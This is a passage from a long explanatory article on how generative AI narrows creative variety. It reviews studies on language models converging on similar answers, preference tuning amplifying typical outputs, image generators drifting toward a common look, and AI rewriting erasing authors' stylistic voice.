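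| Help on offer | Share who accepted | Group's diversity (unassisted work = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A finished answer to copy | 50% | 84 |
| A draft to edit | 53% | 94 |
| Ideas to write up | 67% | 105 |

The group that accepted help most often had the most varied work. The figures closely matched the 83, 91 and 104 from the artificial mixtures. In this experiment, variety depended more on what people took from the AI than on how many of them used it.

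Work can still become more alike when AI supplies only the ideas, as the 2024 story experiment found. Nguyen and colleagues' main study used a different model. In that study, people who wrote from AI ideas produced more varied hypotheses than people who worked without AI, but slightly less varied stories.

A fall in average diversity does not show that the most unusual work is disappearing. Anderson and colleagues counted ideas that no other participant had, and found an average of 0.74 per person with ChatGPT and 0.97 with the cards. This was not statistically significant, though a study of 33 people could easily have missed a real difference.

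## Why do language models give similar answers?

Writers who each use a different chatbot might not start to write alike, provided the chatbots differ enough. The experiments described so far provide little evidence on this, because in most of them everyone used the same model.

### Do different models agree with each other?

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and to 102 people recruited online. One test asks for unusual uses for a common object, such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, writing whatever word comes to mind next. The last asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used only seven of the models, each from a different developer.

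Individually, the models did about as well as the people. They scored slightly higher for originality on two tests and slightly lower on the word chain. But the models' answers were much more similar to each other than the people's were, as measured by the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between two respondents' answers.

| Test | Seven models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 |
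| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Length could explain part of the first result, since the models initially described each use in more words than people did. Wenger and Kenett reworded the request until the lengths roughly matched, then ran a stricter check using only one-word uses. The gap between models and people halved from 0.28 to 0.14 but did not close. The ten-word test is better evidence on this point because every answer has the same length.

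Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between their answers on the uses test from 0.46 to 0.58. Telling them to be "unoriginal, bland, and soulless" also raised it, to 0.49. Neither instruction brought it near the human figure.

Switching to another company's model would not have helped much. On a longer version of the uses test, five versions of Meta's Llama had an average distance of 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. The sample of seven is small, all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and listing uses for a fork is very different from writing a novel. Still, the study compares models with people, which the best-known paper on the subject does not.

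### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 70 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, chosen from 26,070 that real users had sent to a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79 per cent of cases, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Sometimes even the wording matched. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both advertised a phone case with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

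The paper's most famous example is a chart of 25 models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time. The answers seemed to use only two metaphors, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim on 15 models, most of them newer, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They collected 750 metaphors for time and used another language model to record each one's vehicle, the thing it compares time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers. The rest were spread across sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, glaciers and more than 20 rarer vehicles, with no second cluster. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

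The two clusters were largely a product of the chart, which reduces long embeddings to two dimensions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, two dimensions captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. Time was also a favourable choice of subject because, of the 12 topics they tried, it produced the least variety within each model. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* uses more careful wording, describing two prominent regions in the chart.

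The answers still show little variety. Among those that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of vehicles (the images used for the comparison) was 1.86, slightly less variety than two equally common ones would give. Nobody has measured how often people would choose a river. The comparison goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so the models may have learned a human cliché.

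The similarity scores overstate the problem, because many pairs of answers with different ideas also score above 0.8, but a real problem remains. Even when Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, about two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The problem persists in the newer set of models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, where answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805.

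Rewording the request changed the answers more than that sampling method did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, the number of independent directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from about 44 to 120. Among answers the labelling model could classify, the share giving the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the strongest wordings.

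The gain in the variety of ideas was less certain. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. Nobody checked whether the metaphors were good. The experiment does suggest that the models still contain less common ideas and can produce some of them when asked, so it matters how training makes those ideas less likely to appear.

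### At what stage does the variety go?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows Olmo 3, an openly published model, from its base version through each later stage of training. Two versions went through instruction tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, but they learned from different examples. The reasoning version learned from answers that two other AI models had written, while the general version learned from a broader mix.

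The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured the average distance between them. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Reasoning version | General version |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

Both versions ended up with about a third of the original diversity, but they lost it at different stages. The general version's developers started from the reasoning version after instruction tuning, rather than from the base model. They trained it further on the broader examples, which recovered some of the lost variety (a median of 40 per cent across the tasks). So diversity depends on the choice of training examples as well as the training method.

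Among 16 stories, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both finished versions. A language model acting as judge still preferred the finished versions' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The reasoning version's vocabulary became more varied while its stories became more alike in meaning. The wording and ideas of college applicants' essays similarly moved in opposite directions.

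Some of the base model's variety was not worth keeping. A model can score well for diversity by giving many different wrong answers, which training removes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss of variety remained on one programming test, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't separate good variety from bad in them. But there is a hint from a third kind of Olmo model, which went straight to reinforcement learning without instruction or preference tuning. It kept almost all the base model's variety in stories, and the judge rated its stories no higher than the base model's.

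In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. After instruction tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most requests. Later training stages raised it only a little, and the requests that produced the most uniform answers stayed nearly the same throughout.

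This seems to conflict with the finding that preference tuning removed 23 points from the general version of Olmo. The tasks may explain much of the difference, because preference tuning had its largest effects on summaries and reasoning about code, which make up little of the other test. Different ideas also score roughly 0.7 for similarity, so Fortier and colleagues' figure is weak evidence that the ideas themselves had converged. Their comparison began after instruction tuning, so it could not show whether that stage created the sameness or exposed sameness that was already there.

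### Planting a metaphor

To find out, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on about 950 general examples, plus 30 that showed how to answer a request for a metaphor. None of the 30 concerned the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They also left out the vehicles that the model might favour for those topics.

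The model still clearly favoured certain answers on every topic except hope. It could not have copied these preferences from the 30 examples, so it presumably learned them in pre-training.

The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic to the examples and retrained the model. They did this several times, each time comparing the topics to a different kind of thing, and asked for 100 metaphors per topic.

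- When the planted metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that vehicle appeared in 48 to 92 per cent of answers, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common vehicle, the figure was only 1 to 12 per cent.
- When it used a food, which the model had never chosen, the food did not catch on for any topic. One model trained on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon" went on writing about rivers.

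Repetition changed the last result. With five to seven copies of the implausible metaphor among the examples, the model began to use it.

In Fortier and colleagues' repetition experiment, the model took up a familiar idea far more readily than a strange one. They conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one, but their own results show that this is too strong. Commercial training sets can contain millions of examples, and a stock plot or phrase could easily occur more than seven times. The experiment also covers only five topics, one kind of writing and one fairly small model.

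They also looked for favourite metaphors in base models, which have had no further training. Given only the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama compared time to many different things, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, Llama chose a river 87 per cent of the time, while the base versions of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 chose a thief 85 and 76 per cent of the time. Metaphors for the other topics were less uniform, and the most common comparison appeared between 16 and 56 per cent of the time.

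Four polite words may have such a large effect because a base model continues whatever kind of text the prompt seems to come from. A sentence about time could come from a song, a comic novel or a school worksheet, and the polite opening makes most of these unlikely. If this explanation is right, much of a base model's variety comes from uncertainty about the type of document, and instruction tuning permanently removes that uncertainty by making every document a reply from a helpful assistant.

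A less interesting explanation is that recent base models were trained on a lot of chatbot output. Fortier and colleagues suggest this may explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge. We can learn little about where chatbots got their habits from a base model that imitates them. The researchers did not examine the pre-training text in detail, and their preliminary analysis found that how often something appears in that text does not by itself predict which vehicle the models converge on.

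### What happens if raters prefer the familiar

Preference tuning could make common answers more dominant even if everyone involved wanted variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate answers have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them often and judge easily read text to be truer and better.

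The argument can be written in a few lines. For a given request, let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, and let $q(y)$ be how good the answer really is. The base model has learned to predict ordinary text, so $p(y)$ serves as a measure of how typical an answer is. The reward that raters give is then, apart from a term that is the same for every answer,

$$r(y) = q(y) + \alpha \ln p(y)$$

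where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If it is zero, only quality counts.

Preference tuning looks for new probabilities that earn a high average reward. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model, called the KL penalty, whose strength is $\beta$. Mathematicians know the best solution to this problem:

$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Putting the biased reward into this formula turns $e^{\alpha \ln p(y)/\beta}$ into $p(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so

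$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to a power greater than 1.

Suppose a base model has three equally good plots for a lighthouse story and chooses them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The effective number of plots falls from 2.8 to 2.3. With a power of 5, the probabilities would be about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Although the plots are equally good, the first becomes more dominant because it was more common to begin with.

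Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5, except that here the change applies to whole answers rather than each token, and training builds it into the model's weights.

The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a collection of rated answers. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of these answers that raters had scored as equally correct. In each pair, the answer that a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher score for helpfulness. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

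These estimates are better evidence that a preference for typical text exists than of how strong it is. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for good writing. HelpSteer is also not a collection of stories or poems, so the estimates may not hold for creative work.

The estimates also use different units from the formula: they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give a power of 6.7, which would remove nearly every answer except the most likely one. For answers of 100 tokens, however, the bias per answer is a hundredth as large, and the power is only about 1.06. The squared lighthouse plots therefore illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate its effect on real models.

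### Other ways that preference tuning could narrow the answers

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) instead attributes the similarity to the KL penalty, arguing that it makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. The formula above shows how this could happen even without typicality bias. Suppose a base model is equally likely to write a happy or a sad ending, and 62 per cent of raters prefer the happy one. In the usual model of ratings, that corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the happy ending becomes $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the sad one, so it appears in more than 99 per cent of the stories.

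The penalty is meant to keep the model close to its varied base version, but the way it is controlled can make answers more similar. It discourages answers that are improbable under the base model and rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers, and a single setting controls both effects. A developer who weakens the penalty so that the model learns more from raters therefore also weakens the pressure towards variety. Slocum and colleagues propose controlling the two effects separately.

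The models that developers use to predict human ratings may add biases that the raters don't have. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item. The rating models agreed less well with people when the answers were of similar quality, and when people disagreed among themselves. Both are common in creative work. If a rating model scores one of two equally good stories slightly higher for no good reason, training will push the language model towards that story every time.

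### How the explanations fit together

The pre-training and preference-tuning explanations partly overlap. Raising probabilities to a power makes the most likely answer more dominant, but only if one answer is already more likely than the others. Fortier and colleagues' experiments suggest that this initial lead comes from pre-training. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports evidence for this. Five base models with no preference tuning gave a higher probability to the answer that raters preferred in 52 to 62 per cent of pairs, so pre-training had already tilted the models towards some of the raters' preferences.

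Biased ratings cannot directly explain much of the sameness in Olmo's answers, because in both studies of Olmo it appeared before the developer had used any ratings. The ratings may have had an indirect effect if they had already been used to train another model whose answers Olmo learned from. The reasoning version of Olmo learned to follow instructions from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and the general version's examples came partly from GPT-4. Those models had been through their own later training, and a new model that learns from their answers can pick up their lack of variety as well as their skill.

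This would also help explain why models from rival companies agree. Jiang and colleagues list shared data and contamination with AI-written text among the possible causes, but developers publish too little about their training for outsiders to check. Training on other chatbots' answers cannot be the only cause, because the Llama model in the planting experiment came to describe time as a river after about a thousand examples, none of them about time.

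The two sides also disagree about how varied a base model's answers can be. Zhang and colleagues treat the base model as diverse, and they try to recover that diversity by asking for several answers together with their probabilities. Fortier and colleagues suspect that changes made after training will not be enough, because the base model also gives similar answers once it is addressed as an assistant. Both could be right about the same model, which may be able to produce dozens of metaphors for time but still compare it to a river whenever it is asked for one as an assistant.

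## Why do image generators drift towards the same look?

Image generators also tend towards certain styles. Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux family of image models, advertises its *FLUX.1 Krea* model as overcoming "the oversaturated 'AI look'". Part of that look comes from developers selecting for attractiveness twice, when they choose the training pictures and when they tune the finished model.

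*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that developers often use to make the first selection of training images. It scores pictures by how attractive people would find them, and it was used to pick about 1.2 billion images from the much larger LAION-5B collection. When the researchers ran the predictor on about 330,000 images from two art datasets, the highest scores went to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by western and Japanese artists. A generator trained only on high-scoring pictures has fewer examples of other subjects and styles to learn from.

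The second selection is preference tuning, which works much as it does for language models. A reward model trained on people's choices between pictures scores the generator's new pictures, and further training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Too much of this training reduces variety, which *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls diversity collapse.

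Averaging people's tastes can remove a style that many of them love. Suppose ten people rate two pictures of a lighthouse out of ten. All of them give a glossy sunset 7, while five give a rough charcoal drawing 9 and five give it 3, for an average of 6. Half the raters prefer the charcoal, but its reward is a point lower. If the generator was equally likely to make either picture before tuning, and $\beta$ in the preference-tuning formula is 0.25, tuning makes the sunset $e^4$, or about 55, times as likely as the charcoal, which then makes up less than 2 per cent of the output.

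A model tuned to different people's ratings may not please any of them much. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) gives the example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Tuning a model to either user's ratings is easy, but tuning it to both satisfies neither user.

### Asking for an ugly picture

Tuning for average taste would matter less if users could still get a different look by asking for it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. They took 300 random captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned images. For each caption, they drew two to four of 12 visual qualities, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion, and had a language model rewrite the caption to request versions of those qualities that count as bad under rating guidelines.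 A plain street scene might become one with murky light and smeared detail. Each generator then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten version.

The first test checked whether reward models gave a higher score to whichever of the two pictures better fit the rewritten caption. The labels for the better fit came from a large vision-language model and agreed well with human judgements.

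| Scoring model | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (matches images to text, no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (the same) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The better-fitting picture was usually the one made from the rewritten caption, so a scorer that always chose the picture from the rewritten caption would have done well. This makes the high scores less impressive and HPSv3's score look worse. In one example, the caption asked for a dark, noisy picture with little detail. On a scale of roughly 0 to 15, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched the caption and 11.56 to the one that didn't. Several of the reward models are built on CLIP or BLIP, so the captions were probably not too hard for them to interpret.

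The way HPSv3's developers collected its training data helps to explain this. Guo and colleagues point out that about 89 per cent of its raters were aged 18 to 40, and that raters had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time to qualify. The developers then kept only the pairs on which raters agreed almost completely. This would have excluded pairs like the sunset and the charcoal drawing, on which people split evenly.

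The second test examined the generators themselves. HPSv3's bias is useful here because a picture that really is rough or murky should get a low score. The table shows average scores for conventional quality.

| Generator | Plain caption | Rewritten caption |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev tuned further for general appeal) | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Flux Krea (tuned to one team's taste) | 12.1 | 7.7 |
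| Nano Banana (Google) | 12.1 | 2.7 |

DanceFlux hardly changed its pictures when given a rewritten caption. In about 64 per cent of cases, the new picture fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. It also had trouble with angry and sad faces. On a measure of whether a face showed the requested emotion, it scored 0.61 for happy faces, but only 0.27 for angry ones and 0.36 for sad ones. Flux Dev scored about 0.5 on all three.

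Tuning for appeal doesn't always have such a large effect. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned with PickScore also made prettier pictures than its base version when asked for ugly ones, but the test found no detectable drop in how often it followed the request. Nano Banana made conventionally attractive or unattractive pictures as requested, and Guo and colleagues say the same of OpenAI's GPT-Image. A developer can therefore give a model a polished default look and still let users choose a different one.

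Guo and colleagues also used HPSv3 to score about 10,000 real paintings from a research collection called LAPIS, each with a caption written by a vision-language model. The paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on HPSv3's August 2025 leaderboard, below most modern image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while highly rated AI pictures can score 10 to 15. The ranking is rough because the paintings and the generators' pictures had different captions, but the results still show that the score is a poor guide to artistic worth. A developer who trains a generator to raise it is moving the generator's output away from much of the art in museums.

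### Two models and no artist

Image generators can drift towards the same look even without a reward model or a user. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) joined two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL made a picture from a sentence, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and Stable Diffusion XL made the next picture from that description. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 very different opening sentences at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs.

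In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Milton describes a run that began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint. By the 34th, the scene was a classical library, and by the 100th, it was a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. Across all the runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night and palatial interiors. Raising the temperature made each step more erratic, but the runs still ended with much the same scenes.

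The number 12 deserves some caution. The researchers used software that sorts any set of texts into groups, and a rule of thumb to choose how many. When they analysed each temperature separately, the same procedure found between 14 and 20 groups, even though each set was only a seventh of the size. Some groups are also broad, such as "sports and action imagery". The drift is real, but Hintze and colleagues go too far in calling the final pictures nearly identical.

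The image generator may not be the main cause. In a further experiment with four generators and four captioning models, the choice of captioning model explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how far the description moved at each step. The choice of generator explained 0.2 per cent, although one of the four was tuned for attractiveness. The captioning model had instructions to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which could favour storms and cathedrals. A 50-word description also leaves out most of what makes a picture unusual.

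A loop like this makes a small tendency visible because the effect builds up. Suppose each round preserves 95 per cent of what was distinctive about the picture before. Five rounds leave 77 per cent, but 100 leave less than 1 per cent. Nothing in the loop can correct the loss, because each model receives only the latest picture or description, not the original sentence. An artist remembers what she wanted, so she can reject the library, put the prime minister back, or stop at the third picture. We can therefore learn something from the experiment about the models' defaults, but very little about what artists make with them.

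How much a person corrects the drift depends on the person and on what the model has learned. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists, laypeople and GPT using image generators, and the artists' images were more varied. But in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation*, a reply to Hintze and colleagues, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath (2026) describe trying to recreate works by the Bangladeshi painter SM Sultan with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They used long, detailed prompts, local languages and help from ChatGPT. The pictures still got everyday things wrong, such as the lungi, a wrapped garment, and replaced local motifs with more generic ones. This is one painter and an older model, but here the difficulty lay in what the model could draw.

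Hintze and colleagues compare this drift to human storytelling, in which stories passed from person to person shift towards whatever is easy to remember. Safir and colleagues also question this comparison, arguing that the images that models drift towards reflect whose pictures are on the web, and with what captions, more than any general law of transmission. Hintze and colleagues themselves suspect that the training data contain too many stock photographs and tourist pictures, but neither group tested this by changing the data.

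### Each generator has its own habits

Software can easily tell apart pictures from four leading open image generators, which suggests that generators are not all drifting to a single look. For *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, and collected 16,000 pictures. A standard image classifier, tested on subjects it had not seen in training, identified the right model every time. When the researchers trained and tested it on pictures shrunk to two pixels by two, it was still right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

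Fine texture alone was enough for 99.8 per cent accuracy. Other differences between the models are easier to describe, and none of the prompts called for them. Qwen-Image draws larger objects and favours dark, green backgrounds. HiDream tends to add windows and brick, FLUX.2 warm tones, and HunyuanImage hazy sunlight.

People found the task much harder. After seeing nine examples from each of two models, 69 participants matched new pictures to the right model 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A second group, told to look at style, texture and background, got 71.6 per cent right. Software can detect consistent differences in grain that most viewers would never notice, so perfect classification doesn't mean that the four models have visibly different styles.

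Sameness within one tool is separate from sameness across tools. A generator that put a brick wall behind everything would be very easy to tell apart from other generators, but its pictures would be very monotonous. An illustrator who switches from HiDream to Qwen-Image will get pictures with different recurring features, which adds a little variety to the pictures in circulation, but everyone else who makes the same switch will get those features too.

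### Replacing the average taste

One response is to predict each person's taste separately. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings from some 200 people, with 15 people rating each of 5,077 AI-generated pictures. Their reward model, PAMELA, uses the picture, its prompt and information about the viewer, including age and past ratings. It needs about 15 ratings from a new viewer to find people with similar taste.

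The gain in accuracy is small. Given two pictures, PAMELA predicted which one a new user had rated higher 66.3 per cent of the time, compared with 64.3 per cent for HPSv3, which makes the same prediction for everyone. On pairs where users disagreed, where personal taste matters most, PAMELA was right 61.4 per cent of the time for people it had learned from and 55.2 per cent for new ones. Some of the errors are noise, since people often give two pictures almost the same score. When Maerten and colleagues left out those pairs, overall accuracy rose to nearly 80 per cent.

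They then used the reward models to steer a generator. A language model proposed 20 rewordings of a prompt, the reward model scored the resulting pictures, and the process repeated up to five times, starting each time from the best result. Six people whose ratings had been used to train PAMELA compared the pictures without knowing how they were made. The study's ranking scores imply that a picture steered to the viewer's own taste would beat the original picture about 57 per cent of the time, one steered by HPSv3 about 65 per cent of the time, and one steered to somebody else's taste about 54 per cent of the time. Slightly more than half of the gain over the original picture came from matching the person, and the rest came from steering with PAMELA, even to somebody else's taste. Pictures steered by HPSv3 did worse than pictures with no steering.

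PAMELA also favours a particular style. Given a prompt for mossy rocks floating in clouds, "inspired by surrealist art", it steered the image towards a physically plausible photograph. Maerten and colleagues count this as a success because their raters tended to prefer realism, but a user who wanted surrealism might agree with Guo and colleagues. Flux Krea follows one team's taste instead of a crowd's, which can give a tool a more distinctive style, but all its users still get that same style.

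### Evidence from art websites

In an early study, *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing website. They compared about 5,800 known AI adopters with other artists, before and after adoption. The adopters' subjects became more alike on average, although their most unusual subjects became slightly more unusual. Their visual style became less novel in both their average and their most unusual work. They also posted more and earned more favourites per view. The adopters chose when to start using AI, so something else in their work may have changed at the same time, although the findings held in several checks for this.

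*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* (Zhou, Lee and Gu, 2025), a follow-up study, covers 31,076 creators up to December 2023. AI users contributed more works with highly unusual subjects in total because they produced so much. Had they produced only as much as other artists, they would have contributed about 2 per cent fewer. The study deliberately measured ideas and ignored visual style, so it can't show whether the earlier narrowing of style continued.

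Some of the narrowing may come from users copying one another's prompts, which would produce similar pictures even if the generator had no bias towards a particular look. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) examined over six million prompts posted in seven months on CivitAI, a website where people share image models and prompts. The prompts grew more alike, and similar prompts were associated with less varied pictures.

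AI pictures added variety to an image marketplace described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, which seems to conflict with evidence that they look alike. Both results can be true, because AI pictures that resemble one another can still add variety to a collection of human ones. That gain depends on people continuing to supply the human pictures, but *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* found that illustrators on the Japanese art website Pixiv who had not taken up AI as a main tool posted less after an image generator launched.

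## Does a text rewritten by AI still sound like its author?

A text rewritten by AI usually sounds less like its author than the original did, at least when software measures the style. In four recent studies, language models rewrote texts that people had written themselves, and in all four the rewrites were more alike in style than the originals. The size of the change depends heavily on what the writer asks for, and correcting grammar changes the style far less than rewriting for clarity or tone. The studies' findings differ on whether the rewrites keep the original meaning.

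In most of the experiments described so far, the AI affected what people came up with. This section covers cases where the writer has already decided what to say and the AI changes the wording.

### Identifying the author by computer

Authorship attribution uses software to identify which of several people wrote a text. It works because people have habits they hardly notice, such as how often they write "but" or where they put commas. The software measures these habits in texts each person is known to have written, then picks the person whose habits most closely match those in the new text.

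Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, turned this into a measure of lost voice called the Idiolect Erasure Rate, or IER. An idiolect is one person's way of using a language. The IER is the software's accuracy on people's original texts minus its accuracy on AI rewrites of the same texts:

$$\text{IER} = A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{rewritten}}$$

The main example uses posts by 50 bloggers, all written before generative AI. LUAR, an encoder designed for authorship attribution, turned about 60 posts by each blogger into embeddings and averaged them to make a profile. It then matched 200 other posts to the nearest profile, 163 of them correctly (81.5 per cent). After Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small openly published language model, rewrote the same 200 posts for clarity and professionalism, LUAR matched only 30 correctly (15 per cent), compared with about four expected from random guessing.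 The IER was therefore 66.5 percentage points.

Malik and Awan repeated the test on emails from the energy company Enron and on news articles from Reuters.

| Type of writing | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites | IER (points) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 81.5% | 15.0% | 66.5 | 2% |
| Work email | 71.3% | 18.8% | 52.5 | 5% |
| News | 71.0% | 70.0% | 1.0 | 4% |

The one-point drop for news could easily be chance, but such a small drop doesn't show that the journalists kept their voices. Each journalist covered a particular subject, so LUAR could identify them by topic, which rewriting doesn't change. When the software used only function words, such as "the" and "of", its accuracy on the news articles fell substantially after rewriting.

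The email result has a different complication, because sign-offs can reveal the author's name. After Malik and Awan removed names from the sign-offs and cut quoted text, LUAR's accuracy on the originals was only 58 per cent. Rewriting still reduced it by 39 percentage points.

The IER also depends on the attribution software. A simpler program that counts short sequences of letters and words identified the authors of 81 per cent of the original blog posts, almost exactly matching LUAR. On the rewrites it still got 42.5 per cent right. A company therefore can't measure its assistant's IER once and publish the figure alone, because it is meaningful only alongside the texts, the instruction and the attribution software used to produce it.

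Correcting grammar had a much smaller effect. When the language model was told to fix only grammar and spelling, the simpler program's score fell by 5 points on blogs and 3.7 on email, and the email drop could have been due to chance. Malik and Awan also tried an older kind of grammar corrector that doesn't generate new text. It lowered LUAR's score on blogs by 15 points, less than a quarter of the drop from full rewriting.

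Commercial models did nearly as much damage as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests that the Qwen model's small size isn't the only cause. The IER was 58.5 points on blogs and 53.8 on email with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and 60.5 and 52.5 with Google's Gemini Flash.

### How much of the author is left?

A high IER can mean that the AI makes everyone write alike, or that it shifts everyone's style in the same direction and leaves the differences between them intact. If an assistant adds two commas to every sentence, a blogger who hardly uses commas will no longer match her old profile, but she will still use fewer than the other bloggers. Because the software was trained on her original posts, it would count her voice as lost in either case.

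Malik and Awan report evidence that the writing became more alike, since the rewrites were harder to tell apart than the originals. But some individual differences survived. In a further test with 20 bloggers, they gave LUAR several posts by the same person at once. It identified every blogger from eight original posts, but its accuracy with rewritten posts levelled off at around 50 per cent. Malik and Awan stress that this is far below 100 per cent, but it is also ten times the accuracy of guessing.

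They caution that the IER measures whether computers can recognise an author, not whether readers can. A friend may recognise you from a story about your sister that the AI left in, even if software can't, while software could identify you by a habit with semicolons that no friend has noticed. Some writers, such as whistleblowers, may also be glad to be hard to identify.

### What changes in the wording

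*Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026) examined which of an author's habits disappear when AI rewrites a text, something an accuracy score can't show. The study used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from sources including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of people talking. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three separate instructions: improve it while preserving its meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, or simply rewrite it. This produced 2,700 rewrites.

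Van Nuenen tracked 13 markers of style. When the models were simply asked to improve the story, all 13 markers moved in the same direction for all three models. Some of the average changes were large.

| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Contractions, such as "can't" | −31% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Average word length | +8.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Stories containing at least one dash | from 26% to 72% |

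In one story about a break-up, the author wrote "I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying", which means the same but sounds calmer. The model also tidied the author's long, breathless sentences, which ran several thoughts together.

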